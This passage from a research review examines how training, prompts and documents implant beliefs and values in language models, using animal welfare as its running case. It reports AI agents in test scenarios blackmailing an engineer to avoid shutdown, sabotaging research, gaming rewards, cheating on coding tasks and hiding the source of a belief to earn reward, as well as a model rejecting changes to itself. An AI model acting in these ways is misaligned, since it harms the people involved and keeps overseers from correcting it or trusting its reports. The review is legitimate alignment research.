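Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 others, each trained by SDF on one fact. For facts that contradicted what the model already knew, it came close to the SDF models on questions about consequences and rough estimates. It did worse under pressure. In one test, the user asked whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. This model stood by the fact more often than the original model did with the same prompt, but less often than the SDF models. The SDF models also did better on questions that assumed the real fact.

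The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. After this training, the model matched SDF on some tests and did better under push-back than before. They warn that the reward was nearly the same as their main measure of belief. A model could earn the reward by learning to hide its source, without believing the fact more strongly. Testing the model on other kinds of questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

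They therefore added a measure that the reward had not used, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. In the original model, the lens found words such as "false" and "incorrect" much more often when the tagged fact was false. In the trained models, this signal was about as weak as in an SDF model answering about its own implanted fact. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, although a model could represent a claim as doubtful without activating those words.

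The results for the largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, are a reason for caution. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it went along with the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Most of the time when it seemed to believe the fact, it was knowingly following the tag. In Slocum's experiments, by contrast, SDF worked at least as well in larger models. Larger models may be better at tracking where a claim came from when the claim is in the prompt, but one pair of studies with different models can't establish that.

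This method combines the two routes by using training to increase the effect of context in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning aims to change the model's answers when nothing is added to the prompt, but Sutradhar and Roger chose training settings that left answers without the tag unchanged. The resulting belief can be fairly deep and still vanish when someone deletes the tag, so depth and persistence are separate properties.

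Developers also train ordinary chat models to treat text in the prompt as an instruction, a user's opinion or a source. How deeply Bentham's footnote affects a model may therefore depend on that training as well as on the argument. In principle, a developer could use the tag method to make a model accept any moral argument it reads, whether or not the argument is sound.

### Moving a belief into another version of the model

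SDF can make a model's other beliefs less accurate. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training an assistant on documents full of invented companies and people made it more likely to treat unrelated fictions as real. Qwen3-14B assigned the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before SDF and a 53% chance after. A model that accepts an implanted claim may therefore have become worse at telling fact from fiction in general.

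The researchers reduced this damage by training an earlier version of the model. They call the method grafting. They take the base model, which has been through pretraining only, run SDF on it, and record how much each weight changes. They then add those changes to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

Here Δ is the change SDF makes to the base model, and the term in brackets is the change post-training had already made. The sum lets the developer approximate the result of training the base model on the documents and then repeating post-training, without actually repeating it.

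In a test with five false facts, grafting implanted the beliefs slightly less strongly than SDF on the finished assistant did (82 against 93 out of 100), but it avoided 73% of the increase in belief in made-up things. In a separate test with documents about an AI's behaviour, the grafted model gave the Tyrell Corporation an 18% chance of being real.

Those documents are closer to values than false facts are, since one of the four behaviours they described was concern for animal welfare. Llama 3.3 70B's belief in the companies and other things made up for the documents averaged 97.8 out of 100 after grafting and 94.8 after ordinary SDF. Its score for showing the described behaviour was 42.5 after grafting and 74.6 after ordinary SDF, compared with 27.2 before training. A model can therefore believe what a set of documents says about the world and still show the described behaviour only weakly.

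SDF also made the model's preferences less consistent. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of items and estimated P, the probability of choosing one item over the other. They scored each pair as 100 × |2P − 1|, so a coin flip scores 0, a 75% preference scores 50, and a choice the model always makes scores 100. Qwen3-14B's average score was 65.3 before training, 44.5 after grafting and 33.4 after ordinary SDF. If training on animal-welfare documents made a model choose the kinder menu more often, a researcher would therefore have to check that its other preferences hadn't simply become weaker.

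Some of this damage depends on the training recipe. When Slocum's team put a tag on every document, belief in fictional and made-up things roughly halved, but the behaviour that the documents described also weakened. The damage also looked different depending on how belief was measured. In the models' own answers, made-up things gained credibility, while in the probe readings mainly real things lost it.

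### Does belief depth fit values?

Slocum's description of a shallow belief depends on the model having already learned the correct answer. The prompted model said that the Kansas amendment had passed, but when challenged, it gave the result it had learned in pretraining. Suppose a model reads Bentham's footnote and condemns battery cages, but when told to answer according to what it really believes, it says that cages are acceptable if they keep eggs affordable. The footnote hasn't displaced the model's usual view, but unlike the Kansas result, that view isn't a fact the model learned. It might reflect the mix of opinions in the training data, or post-training that encouraged cautious answers on disputed subjects.

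It is still reasonable to measure the depth of values. The tests of spread and resistance to pressure measure what a model does, so they don't require moral questions to have objective answers. A researcher could record the model's usual view before training, then check whether the new view appears in its answers about mousetraps and live fish, and whether it persists after a warning or a debate. People also hold some moral convictions more deeply than others, and we can usually tell which without settling whether morality is objective.

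The harm test might work even better for values than for facts. A model that only pretends to care about hens should stop when the pretence requires a sacrifice, and willingness to make sacrifices is part of what it means for a value to guide choices. The plausibility result also suggests that a view to which the model already gives some probability, such as that hens' suffering counts for something, should be easier to implant than one that almost everyone rejects. These experiments did not test that prediction with moral claims.

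One argument against using belief depth is that a model scores lower for changing its mind even when it has a good reason. In Slocum's debates, the opponent argued for the truth, so the researchers knew that a model defending 450 °F was both stubborn and wrong. In a debate about caged hens, a model that keeps its view might be showing conviction or ignoring a good objection. Models also often change their moral answers in debates, so the score depends heavily on the opponent. Using both weak and strong objections would help, but someone would first have to decide which objections are strong.

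The scoring method is also less suited to moral answers. Slocum's judge discarded ambiguous replies, and the unmodified model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about events after its training data. A question about caged eggs could easily produce many replies saying that reasonable people disagree. Discarding those replies would make the model's view look more settled than it is. Counting them as disbelief would also be wrong, because giving weight to both animal suffering and food prices is a moral position.

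When a value fails to spread to new situations, the failure is also harder to interpret than it would be for a fact, because other considerations can outweigh a value. If a model orders caged eggs for a hospital with a tight budget, a researcher would have to vary the price to learn whether the model's concern for animal welfare was shallow or was outweighed by cost.

Truth probes are the least suitable part of the method, because on a disputed moral claim they might measure how common the opinion is rather than whether it is true. Training a probe on moral statements that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, such as "torturing a dog for fun is wrong", wouldn't solve this, because the probe might still learn to detect agreement. If moral claims can't be true at all, a "true" reading could mean at most that the model endorses the claim.

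The full set of tests therefore applies only to Bentham's factual premise that animals can suffer. For his moral conclusion, the behavioural tests can show how settled a model's view is, but they can't show that the model has discovered something it already knew.

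## Does training on reasons change conduct more than training on examples?

In the most detailed experiments so far, models behaved better after training on replies that explained a good choice than on replies that only made it. But one company ran these experiments on its own models, and none of them varied only the reasons. Other researchers have found that a few later examples can override what a model learned from a very large number of documents. Nearly all of this work is about AI agents that could blackmail, sabotage or break rules. Unlike most of the experiments on false facts, it therefore deals with choices, but few people would dispute which choice was right, whereas many would in the case of caged eggs.

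Most training texts in these studies combine at least two of the following: reasons, descriptions of a character, and demonstrations of conduct, so it is hard to tell which one changed the model.

### Resisting temptation, with and without an explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training at Anthropic. A year earlier, the company had reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because it offers the model a wrongful way to reach its goal. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results from three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone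 for a crime.

In the test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptation 22% of the time. The researchers wrote tens of thousands of scenarios much like those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant behaved properly. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Picking the replies rated highest by the model Anthropic used to score answers was even less effective.

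The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while a model wrote the replies, and deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only replies in which the assistant resisted. Fine-tuning on these replies lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

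Two of the published replies show what changed. In one, written without added instructions, an AI that inspects ships' propellers considered a suggestion to sabotage a rival system. It discussed at length how dangerous the rival was, then briefly refused because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the other, written with the instructions, an AI in charge of security refused to alter performance data. It cited the rule against doing so, agreed that the measure was unfair, and planned to object through proper channels.

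Both replies give a reason, and both reach the right decision. The second gives more reasons, but it also shows better conduct, because the AI declines to cheat and openly raises the problem. The fall from 15% to 3% could therefore come from the reasons, the conduct or both. Kutasov and colleagues credit the reasoning, meaning the explanation in the reply itself, since the models had private reasoning turned off in these datasets.

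### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The training examples least like the test were the most efficient. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a user who protects a power grid wants to let software take larger defensive measures without human approval, because attackers now move faster than the staff can. Claude declines to name a threshold for approval, asks why an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse and requiring a human to approve serious ones.

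Training on three million tokens of such advice lowered the rate on the honeypots to about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot examples with added instructions. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* puts the rate after advice training at zero, but later figures imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour than models trained on either amount of honeypot data. This is the study's strongest evidence that a model can learn something general from reasoned replies. By analogy, a canteen assistant trained only to advise people on awkward purchasing decisions would start to buy differently itself.

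But reasons alone don't seem to be enough. To make the advice data, a model first drafted each reply with instructions to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The first drafts probably gave reasons too, so the rewriting must have improved either those reasons or something else, such as the advice itself. The researchers did not separate these two possibilities.

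In the blackmail test, the model's explanations changed along with its choices. Models that blackmail Kyle typically call it an ethical grey area and go ahead because a shutdown would end their mission. After the advice training, a model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulation through threats, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. We'd expect this whether the model had learned to reason its way to better conduct or had learned the conduct and an explanation to go with it.

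Some improvements came without any added reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on harmful requests with reinforcement learning, they added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that the task didn't need. The models then improved faster on the honeypots, probably because the training looked a little more like an agent's work. In research on reinforcement learning for beneficial behaviour, OpenAI reported that training in one domain improved alignment in unrelated ones. So training that rewards good conduct can sometimes generalize widely, even if the demonstrations in Anthropic's first attempt did not.

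### Teaching a constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including the villains of science fiction. In one research-sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If their explanation is right, changing what the model has learned about how AIs behave should improve its own behaviour, even without demonstrations in chat form.

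The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning on a base model. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discussed the constitution or fitted a world where it existed. Some were neutral or critical. The researchers added stories about AIs that behaved as the constitution recommends, then fine-tuned the model on general chat data so it could work as an assistant. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates come from different models and a single honeypot, so they don't show whether documents work better or worse than advice.

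Many of the stories described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user, and none were about blackmail. One set of about 12,000 showed characters setting healthy boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm, and narrated their thoughts. Adding this set reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers meant the narration to convey the reasons for an action as well as the action, but they acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

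They also don't report a comparison with training on documents about an unrelated subject. For the first set of stories, the comparison model had no document stage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the values in the documents and how much from training on millions of tokens about AI and ethics.

To test whether the training format mattered, the researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asked a suitable question and the assistant answered with a lightly reworded version of the text. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about the assistant's values.

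Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this follows from what a model has already learned from each format. In pretraining, it acquires most of its knowledge from documents, so it treats a new document as another source of facts. It mostly learns from chat how an assistant uses that knowledge. When an assistant in the training data states something the model has never come across, the model could learn that the statement is true, or that assistants invent things when asked about the subject. They present this as a hypothesis and say they don't fully understand the result.

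The constitution tests on which documents did best measured knowledge. That result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that training on a belief works best when the sentences appear as the model's own replies, because they measured which reactions a model chose. A team at Google DeepMind found the same division between knowledge and behaviour when it taught positive traits to Gemini 3 Flash. Documents describing Gemini's traits taught the model to list them much more effectively than chat demonstrations did. The demonstrations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and the documents did so on most. The team's early document-trained models could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

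Among Anthropic's models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. But the models with the best recall had often trained on more documents, so the extra training could have improved recall, answers and conduct without better recall causing better conduct.

The same model gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what the model itself thinks. The gap persisted when the chat training included good answers about the assistant's values, and in Claude Opus 4.5, a later commercial model. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model had not fully identified with the character in the documents.

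A model taught values by description could correctly report that Claude gives weight to the suffering of hens, but answer less firmly when asked for its own view.

The researchers also tested whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on documents about the constitution, then on general examples, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout, and the documents seemed to help them gain more from the later training.

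The later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, so it was a mild test of whether their effect would last. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewards cheating.

### Similar documents in other models

Tice and colleagues provide the main independent support for Anthropic's approach. Their small models chose the misaligned option much less often after pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well. The finished assistant then chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. The method lowered scores on ordinary tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

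Adding these documents worked better than removing depictions of AI behaving badly. Tice and colleagues think this may be because many of the documents show an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it, whereas a model that has never read about deception may not recognize it as an option to reject.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is training on documents after pretraining and before the model learns to be an assistant. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

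On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects, with two exceptions. When the three copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

Blackmail was one of the exceptions. The copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, but both behaved better than the copy trained on neither. Training on text about misconduct may therefore reduce it even when the AIs in the text misbehave, perhaps by making the model more alert to the issue. This is a good reason to add the missing control to Anthropic's experiments. However, OpenAI's researchers tested only one kind of document and remain interested in others, such as texts that explain a developer's rules.

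The Google DeepMind team had more success with documents, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely reduced the model's abilities. The team found that it helped to plan which trait each document would illustrate, how Gemini would show it, and why that action was an example of the trait. The best list of traits also explained when not to follow them and how to weigh them against each other. The team didn't test these features one at a time, so its findings are useful as practical advice but don't show that explanations caused the improvement.

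The team used demonstrations to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, but the model learned to ask all the time, even about 1 + 1. Each example was reasonable, but nearly all of them contained vague requests. A model trained on a thousand orders without caged eggs might similarly learn to raise hen welfare whenever someone mentions breakfast. Explaining when the concern applies could help, but so could including many requests to which it doesn't apply.

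### The charter and the cheapest crew

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding public test of document training in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk could be motivated either by saving money, which meant hiring the cheapest crews, or by following a charter that never mentions cost.

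Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run only if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any speciality the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. The charter is loosely egalitarian, since it shares out the work.

Baines and colleagues midtrained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter and others on documents about clerks who seek profit. In the main experiments, they used 190 million tokens of these documents to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights. They then gave each model some general training as an assistant, followed by training on 8,192 examples of the clerk's work. In the ambiguous examples, the charter and profit favoured the same crew, so these examples taught the task without showing which motive to follow. Finally, the researchers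 tested the models on runs where the two motives favoured different crews.

| Subject of the documents | Later examples | How often the model followed the motive in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Following the charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Seeking profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Seeking profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

The 2% amounted to 164 examples, whose total length Baines and colleagues give as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. Either figure is tiny next to 190 million. The documents could determine how a model interpreted ambiguous examples, but a small number of clear examples had more influence than the documents did.

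This is less strange than the percentages make it seem. The clerk chose profit in all 164 later examples where the motives conflicted, so the profit motive fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits 8,028. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter would pick the cheaper crew by mistake in 5% of conflicts, and a clerk who seeks profit would pick it in 95%. Each of the 164 examples is then 19 times as likely under the profit motive, and together they favour it by a factor of 19<sup>164</sup>, a number with 210 digits. Language models don't update their answers by this rule, but training does reward them for fitting the examples.

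So the model may have learned correctly from data that its developer would call wrong. This is still a serious problem because nobody can check every example in a large training set, and an assistant's training is likely to include many examples of giving customers what they want at the lowest price. If 164 orders in a set of 8,192 included the cheapest caged eggs, they could easily outweigh many documents about an assistant that cares about hens.

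Price also mattered again. The model trained on ambiguous examples had kept to the charter even as the charter's crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest one. After the 164 examples, the charter largely stopped guiding its choices, and the model followed it less as the price difference grew.

The change did not show up in conversation. The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as they had without the conflicting examples. Its conduct no longer matched its stated view, so a researcher who only interviewed the model would have concluded that the document training had worked.

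Reinforcement learning had a similar effect even when the examples were ambiguous. Baines and colleagues used another model, Gemma 4, and rewarded correct assignments instead of training it on finished ones. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by only 8%, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

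### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A developer can't demonstrate the right choice for every situation, so the main hope is that documents will cover what the examples leave out. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later examples. This time all of those examples clearly favoured the charter.

The models learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On the two clauses that were not demonstrated, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the largest Gemma 3 model. With the documents, the models still broke these clauses about half the time or more.

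The documents themselves contained many worked examples of clerks applying the charter. When the researchers replaced the examples that dealt with the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the improvement fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. This could mean that GLM kept 73% of its 34-point gain, leaving about 25 points, or that it lost 73%, leaving about 9.

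In a second setting, models read documents about an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning on programs that used four of the language's rules taught the models those rules, but made them less likely to follow four others that appeared only in the documents. Training on examples had apparently led the models to apply less of what they had read.

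These results suggest that a description works better when it includes examples of the conduct it describes. An article that only says an assistant cares about animals might have less effect than one that shows how the assistant handles an order for fish, a choice of mousetrap and a customer's complaint about the price. Bentham's footnote contains no examples of this kind.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, found another limit to what can be learned from descriptions. They trained four models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's adherence to other values changed when two values conflicted. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. For example, if a model acted on its concern for animals in 40% of conflicts before training on honesty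 and 55% afterwards, it gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, so its score would be 0.25.

The researchers then tried to predict these side effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations as it applied the values was a better predictor (0.45). Someone who reads a list of values therefore can't easily tell which others will change when a model learns one of them. The result doesn't show whether the descriptions would work as training text, because the researchers didn't train models on them.

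### Can both sets of results be right?

The findings of *Teaching Claude Why* and *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* conflict less than their titles and apparently opposite advice suggest. In Anthropic's experiments, documents, chat examples and reinforcement learning all promoted the same kind of conduct, and their benefits were cumulative. Baines and colleagues also found that documents help when later training reinforces the same conduct. Most of their negative results come from cases where later training conflicted with the documents, left the motive open or omitted a rule. Anthropic's published experiments hardly tested such cases.

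Scale doesn't obviously explain the difference. Anthropic's largest set of documents was a little over 300 million tokens, and Baines and colleagues went up to a billion without removing the sensitivity to conflicting examples. Anthropic may have had a better base model, documents or training methods. Baines and colleagues say they would expect that of a leading developer, and that they based their own approach on what companies have published.

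The content of the rules may matter more. Blackmail is wrong by almost any standard in a model's pretraining data, so much of that text supports a constitution that forbids it. No model had read that a trading run should go to the crew with the fewest runs that year. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world so that earlier knowledge would not confuse the results, but this may also have made the charter unusually easy to displace. Profit, by contrast, is a familiar motive. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts took hold better when the model already found them plausible, and the same could be true of values.

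Pretraining text gives Bentham's argument mixed support. Plenty of it says that animal suffering matters, while a lot of it treats eggs as ordinary groceries. Documents about kindness to animals would therefore have more support from pretraining than the charter had, but would conflict with it more than a rule against blackmail would.

The tests also required different behavior. A model passes a honeypot by not doing something terrible, and it can pass for many reasons, for example because it is generally cautious or suspects a test. The shipping clerk has to apply a precise procedure and gets no credit for caution. A low blackmail rate is therefore weaker evidence of a particular value than a high rate of charter choices, although it matters far more in practice.

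Neither study settles the question for other models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its training works, it designed both the training and most of the tests, and outside researchers can't retrain Claude to check. It also improved many other parts of its training at the same time, so the good behaviour of its recent commercial models can't be attributed to these methods alone. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, and their main conclusions rest on one simple task. Anthropic can claim that reasoned replies and documents reduced serious misconduct in its own models on the tests it ran. The results from Baines and colleagues support the view that document training alone doesn't protect a motive from later examples that contradict it, at least when the motive is unfamiliar.

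### Do the reasons themselves make a difference?

The table separates the contents of the main training texts.

| Training text | Reasons | Description of a character | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first honeypot replies | Some | No | Yes |
| Honeypot replies written with added instructions | More | No | Yes, and often better conduct |
| Anthropic's advice to users | Yes | No | Only the giving of advice |
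| Anthropic's constitutional documents and stories | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baines's charter documents | Not varied | Yes | Yes, unless removed |

None of these comparisons changes only the reasons while keeping the description and the conduct fixed, and neither does Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work on animal compassion.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closest to doing so. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The first gave no reasons. In the second, the stated reason for following the rules was that the constitution assigned them. In the third, they derived the other four rules from the one about America, for example by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting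 American AI not to do harm.

The researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model, on each version, using documents, sample replies and reinforcement learning. The models learned the reasons as well as the rules. When asked why it had made a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the American justification cited benefits to America.

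The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this training, the share of such requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. The copies that had learned a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and caught up with the original by 120 steps. All three copies ended up about equally harmful, so the reasons made almost no difference. In another experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the two copies tested cheated about equally often.

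Training on reasons didn't stop the models from making excuses for breaking the rules either. In 92% of their harmful answers, the copies reasoned that the rule against harm didn't cover the request, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. These excuses were about as common, and of much the same kind, in the copy trained on the reasons for the rule as in the copies trained without them.

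Earlier research suggested that training on reasons does help. Khursheed and colleagues report that a team led by Chloe Li found models were less likely to reinterpret their rules as an excuse for breaking them when the training text explained the values behind those rules. But Li's team tested its models without first rewarding them for misconduct. Training on reasons might therefore improve how a model applies its rules in ordinary use, yet fail to stop it from breaking them when later training rewards it for doing so.

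There are other reasons to be cautious about the null result. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one copy of one small model on each constitution, so chance differences between the copies could have hidden a modest effect. All three copies also had reinforcement learning that rewarded them for following the rules, which may have evened out any differences the reasons had made earlier.

The justification was also peculiar because it treats harm as bad only in that it damages trust in American AI. That gives a model little reason to refuse a harmful request that nobody will find out about. Bentham's reason is the hens' suffering, which is the same whether or not anyone sees it. The experiment tested whether attaching a reason to a rule helps, but not whether a reason works better when it explains what is wrong with the act.

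## How long does each kind of change last?

A change made by a prompt lasts as long as the text stays in the context window or is repeatedly put back. A change made by training has no fixed end, but later training on other material can weaken it quickly. In one experiment on compassion for animals, training on documents initially had a large advantage over training on questions and answers, but lost it after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training.

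### How memory carries a prompted change forward

A model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, even though chat products often seem to remember earlier conversations. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes information in the weights, in the current context, and in storage outside the model, such as user profiles and logs. These products copy selected items from this outside storage into later prompts. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes such features as "retrieval, not retention", because the model only reads the copied text.

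According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have memory that works across conversations, typically holding the user's preferences and facts about the user. Suppose someone discusses Bentham's footnote with an assistant on Monday, and the product saves the note "User thinks battery cages are wrong." On Friday the user asks for a shopping list, and the product adds the note, m, to the prompt, but not the footnote, c. The effect on Friday is the difference between p(y | x, m; θ) and p(y | x; θ).

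The assistant may well leave out the caged eggs, but it now has only the user's opinion, without Bentham's reasons. A change that survives this way is closer to deference than to persuasion, and *PersistBench* warns that stored memories could make models more sycophantic. A summary that replaces the early part of a long conversation can also drop the argument and keep only the conclusion.

Geng and colleagues imagine a user who notices an assistant's moral stance drifting as history builds up over many sessions. In their experiments, longer texts tended to cause larger shifts, but the text itself stayed in the context window, so the results don't show how much of a shift remains once a product has reduced the text to a few notes. A change that depends on saved notes affects only the user they belong to and ends when that user deletes them, whereas a trained change affects everyone who uses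 the model.

### Documents about compassionate assistants

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested how well a trained value survives. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generate about 2,500 policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and other documents that linked compassion for animals with being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. A template supplied the central claim, that AI systems trained to have those qualities "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities". The documents varied in institution, subject area and type, but repeated the same key phrases.

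The documents deliberately contained no moral arguments and no instructions to care about animals. They presented attention to welfare as something competent institutions do because it brings better results. In one invented memo, wildlife-friendly planning in Singapore improves crop yields nearby. The experiment therefore can't show how long the effect of Bentham's argument would last. A model might also have learned from these documents that kindness brings practical benefits, which would give it little reason to choose the more expensive eggs.

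For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to relocate a colony of foxes from a park. In another, a farmer wants to schedule spraying for 1,200 acres of corn and doesn't mention animals. A language model marks each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer suggests less harmful options that cost little more. An assistant that refuses to discuss the subject scores badly.

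| Later instruction training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial gap is hard to interpret because the two copies received very different amounts of training. The document copy learned from every word of its documents, 5.12 million tokens in total. The other copy learned only from the assistant's answers, which averaged 74 tokens and totaled 0.19 million. That is a ratio of about 27 to 1, or about 16 to 1 using the figure of 3 million document tokens given elsewhere in the paper. The questions were also often leading. One was whether yaks on organic farms were more likely to suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment", and the answer began with "Yes". When the researchers rewrote the questions neutrally, training on documents still did better by 7 percentage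 points.

### Did the effect disappear?

The documents lost their advantage over question-and-answer training, but some of their effect may have remained. Part of the gap closed because the copy trained on questions and answers improved by 11 points during training unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this improvement came from differences in format between the two sets of questions and answers. ANIMA also partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. Ordinary instruction data alone raised the untrained base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

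A better comparison is with a control model that the researchers trained the same way, but on documents about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%, so about 11 points of the effect remained.

The paper's statements about durability conflict. Its abstract says the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples. Its list of contributions says the increase in compassion survives conventional fine-tuning, and its conclusion says document training held up better than instruction training. The urban-density comparison supports the claim that the increase survives. The claim that document training held up better has much less support, since the document copy lost about 25 points while the other copy lost none.

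The same control helped show that the training also affected the model's compassion towards humans. The training documents were only about animals, but the model trained on them also scored higher on a 15-question test of this. In one question, a user wanted a homeless person outside their office to stop asking for money. The difference was statistically significant before and after further instruction training (p = 0.007 and p = 0.009). However, the test also included questions about seeking power, and models with little instruction training sometimes answered in gibberish.

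The compassionate model also more often rejected proposed changes to itself, whether they traded ability for compassion or compassion for ability. These refusals don't protect its compassion, because training changes the weights regardless of its answers.

Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs kept much of their effect through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference, since they added documents to a finished assistant and Tice's team started with base models. But in another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started with a base model, and ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced its compassion score. The amount of text may also explain the difference, because Tice's documents made up about 1% of all the models' training text.

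### Some later training does more damage

The content of the later training may matter more than the number of examples. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B base model that had been trained on 3,000 documents about animal compassion. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarizing, and another on 5,000 coding examples. On the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA, the model scored 60.2% before this training, 35.7% after helpfulness training and 65.2% after coding training.

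In one question, a farmer was considering culling several hundred wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness described only permits, fencing and the cost per head. The model trained on coding also presented culling as an effective option, but it noted that killing the horses humanely is difficult and suggested fertility control or adoption.

The pattern held on questions in other languages, although all the later training was in English. The coding model scored 48.6% on these questions and the helpfulness model 22.9%.

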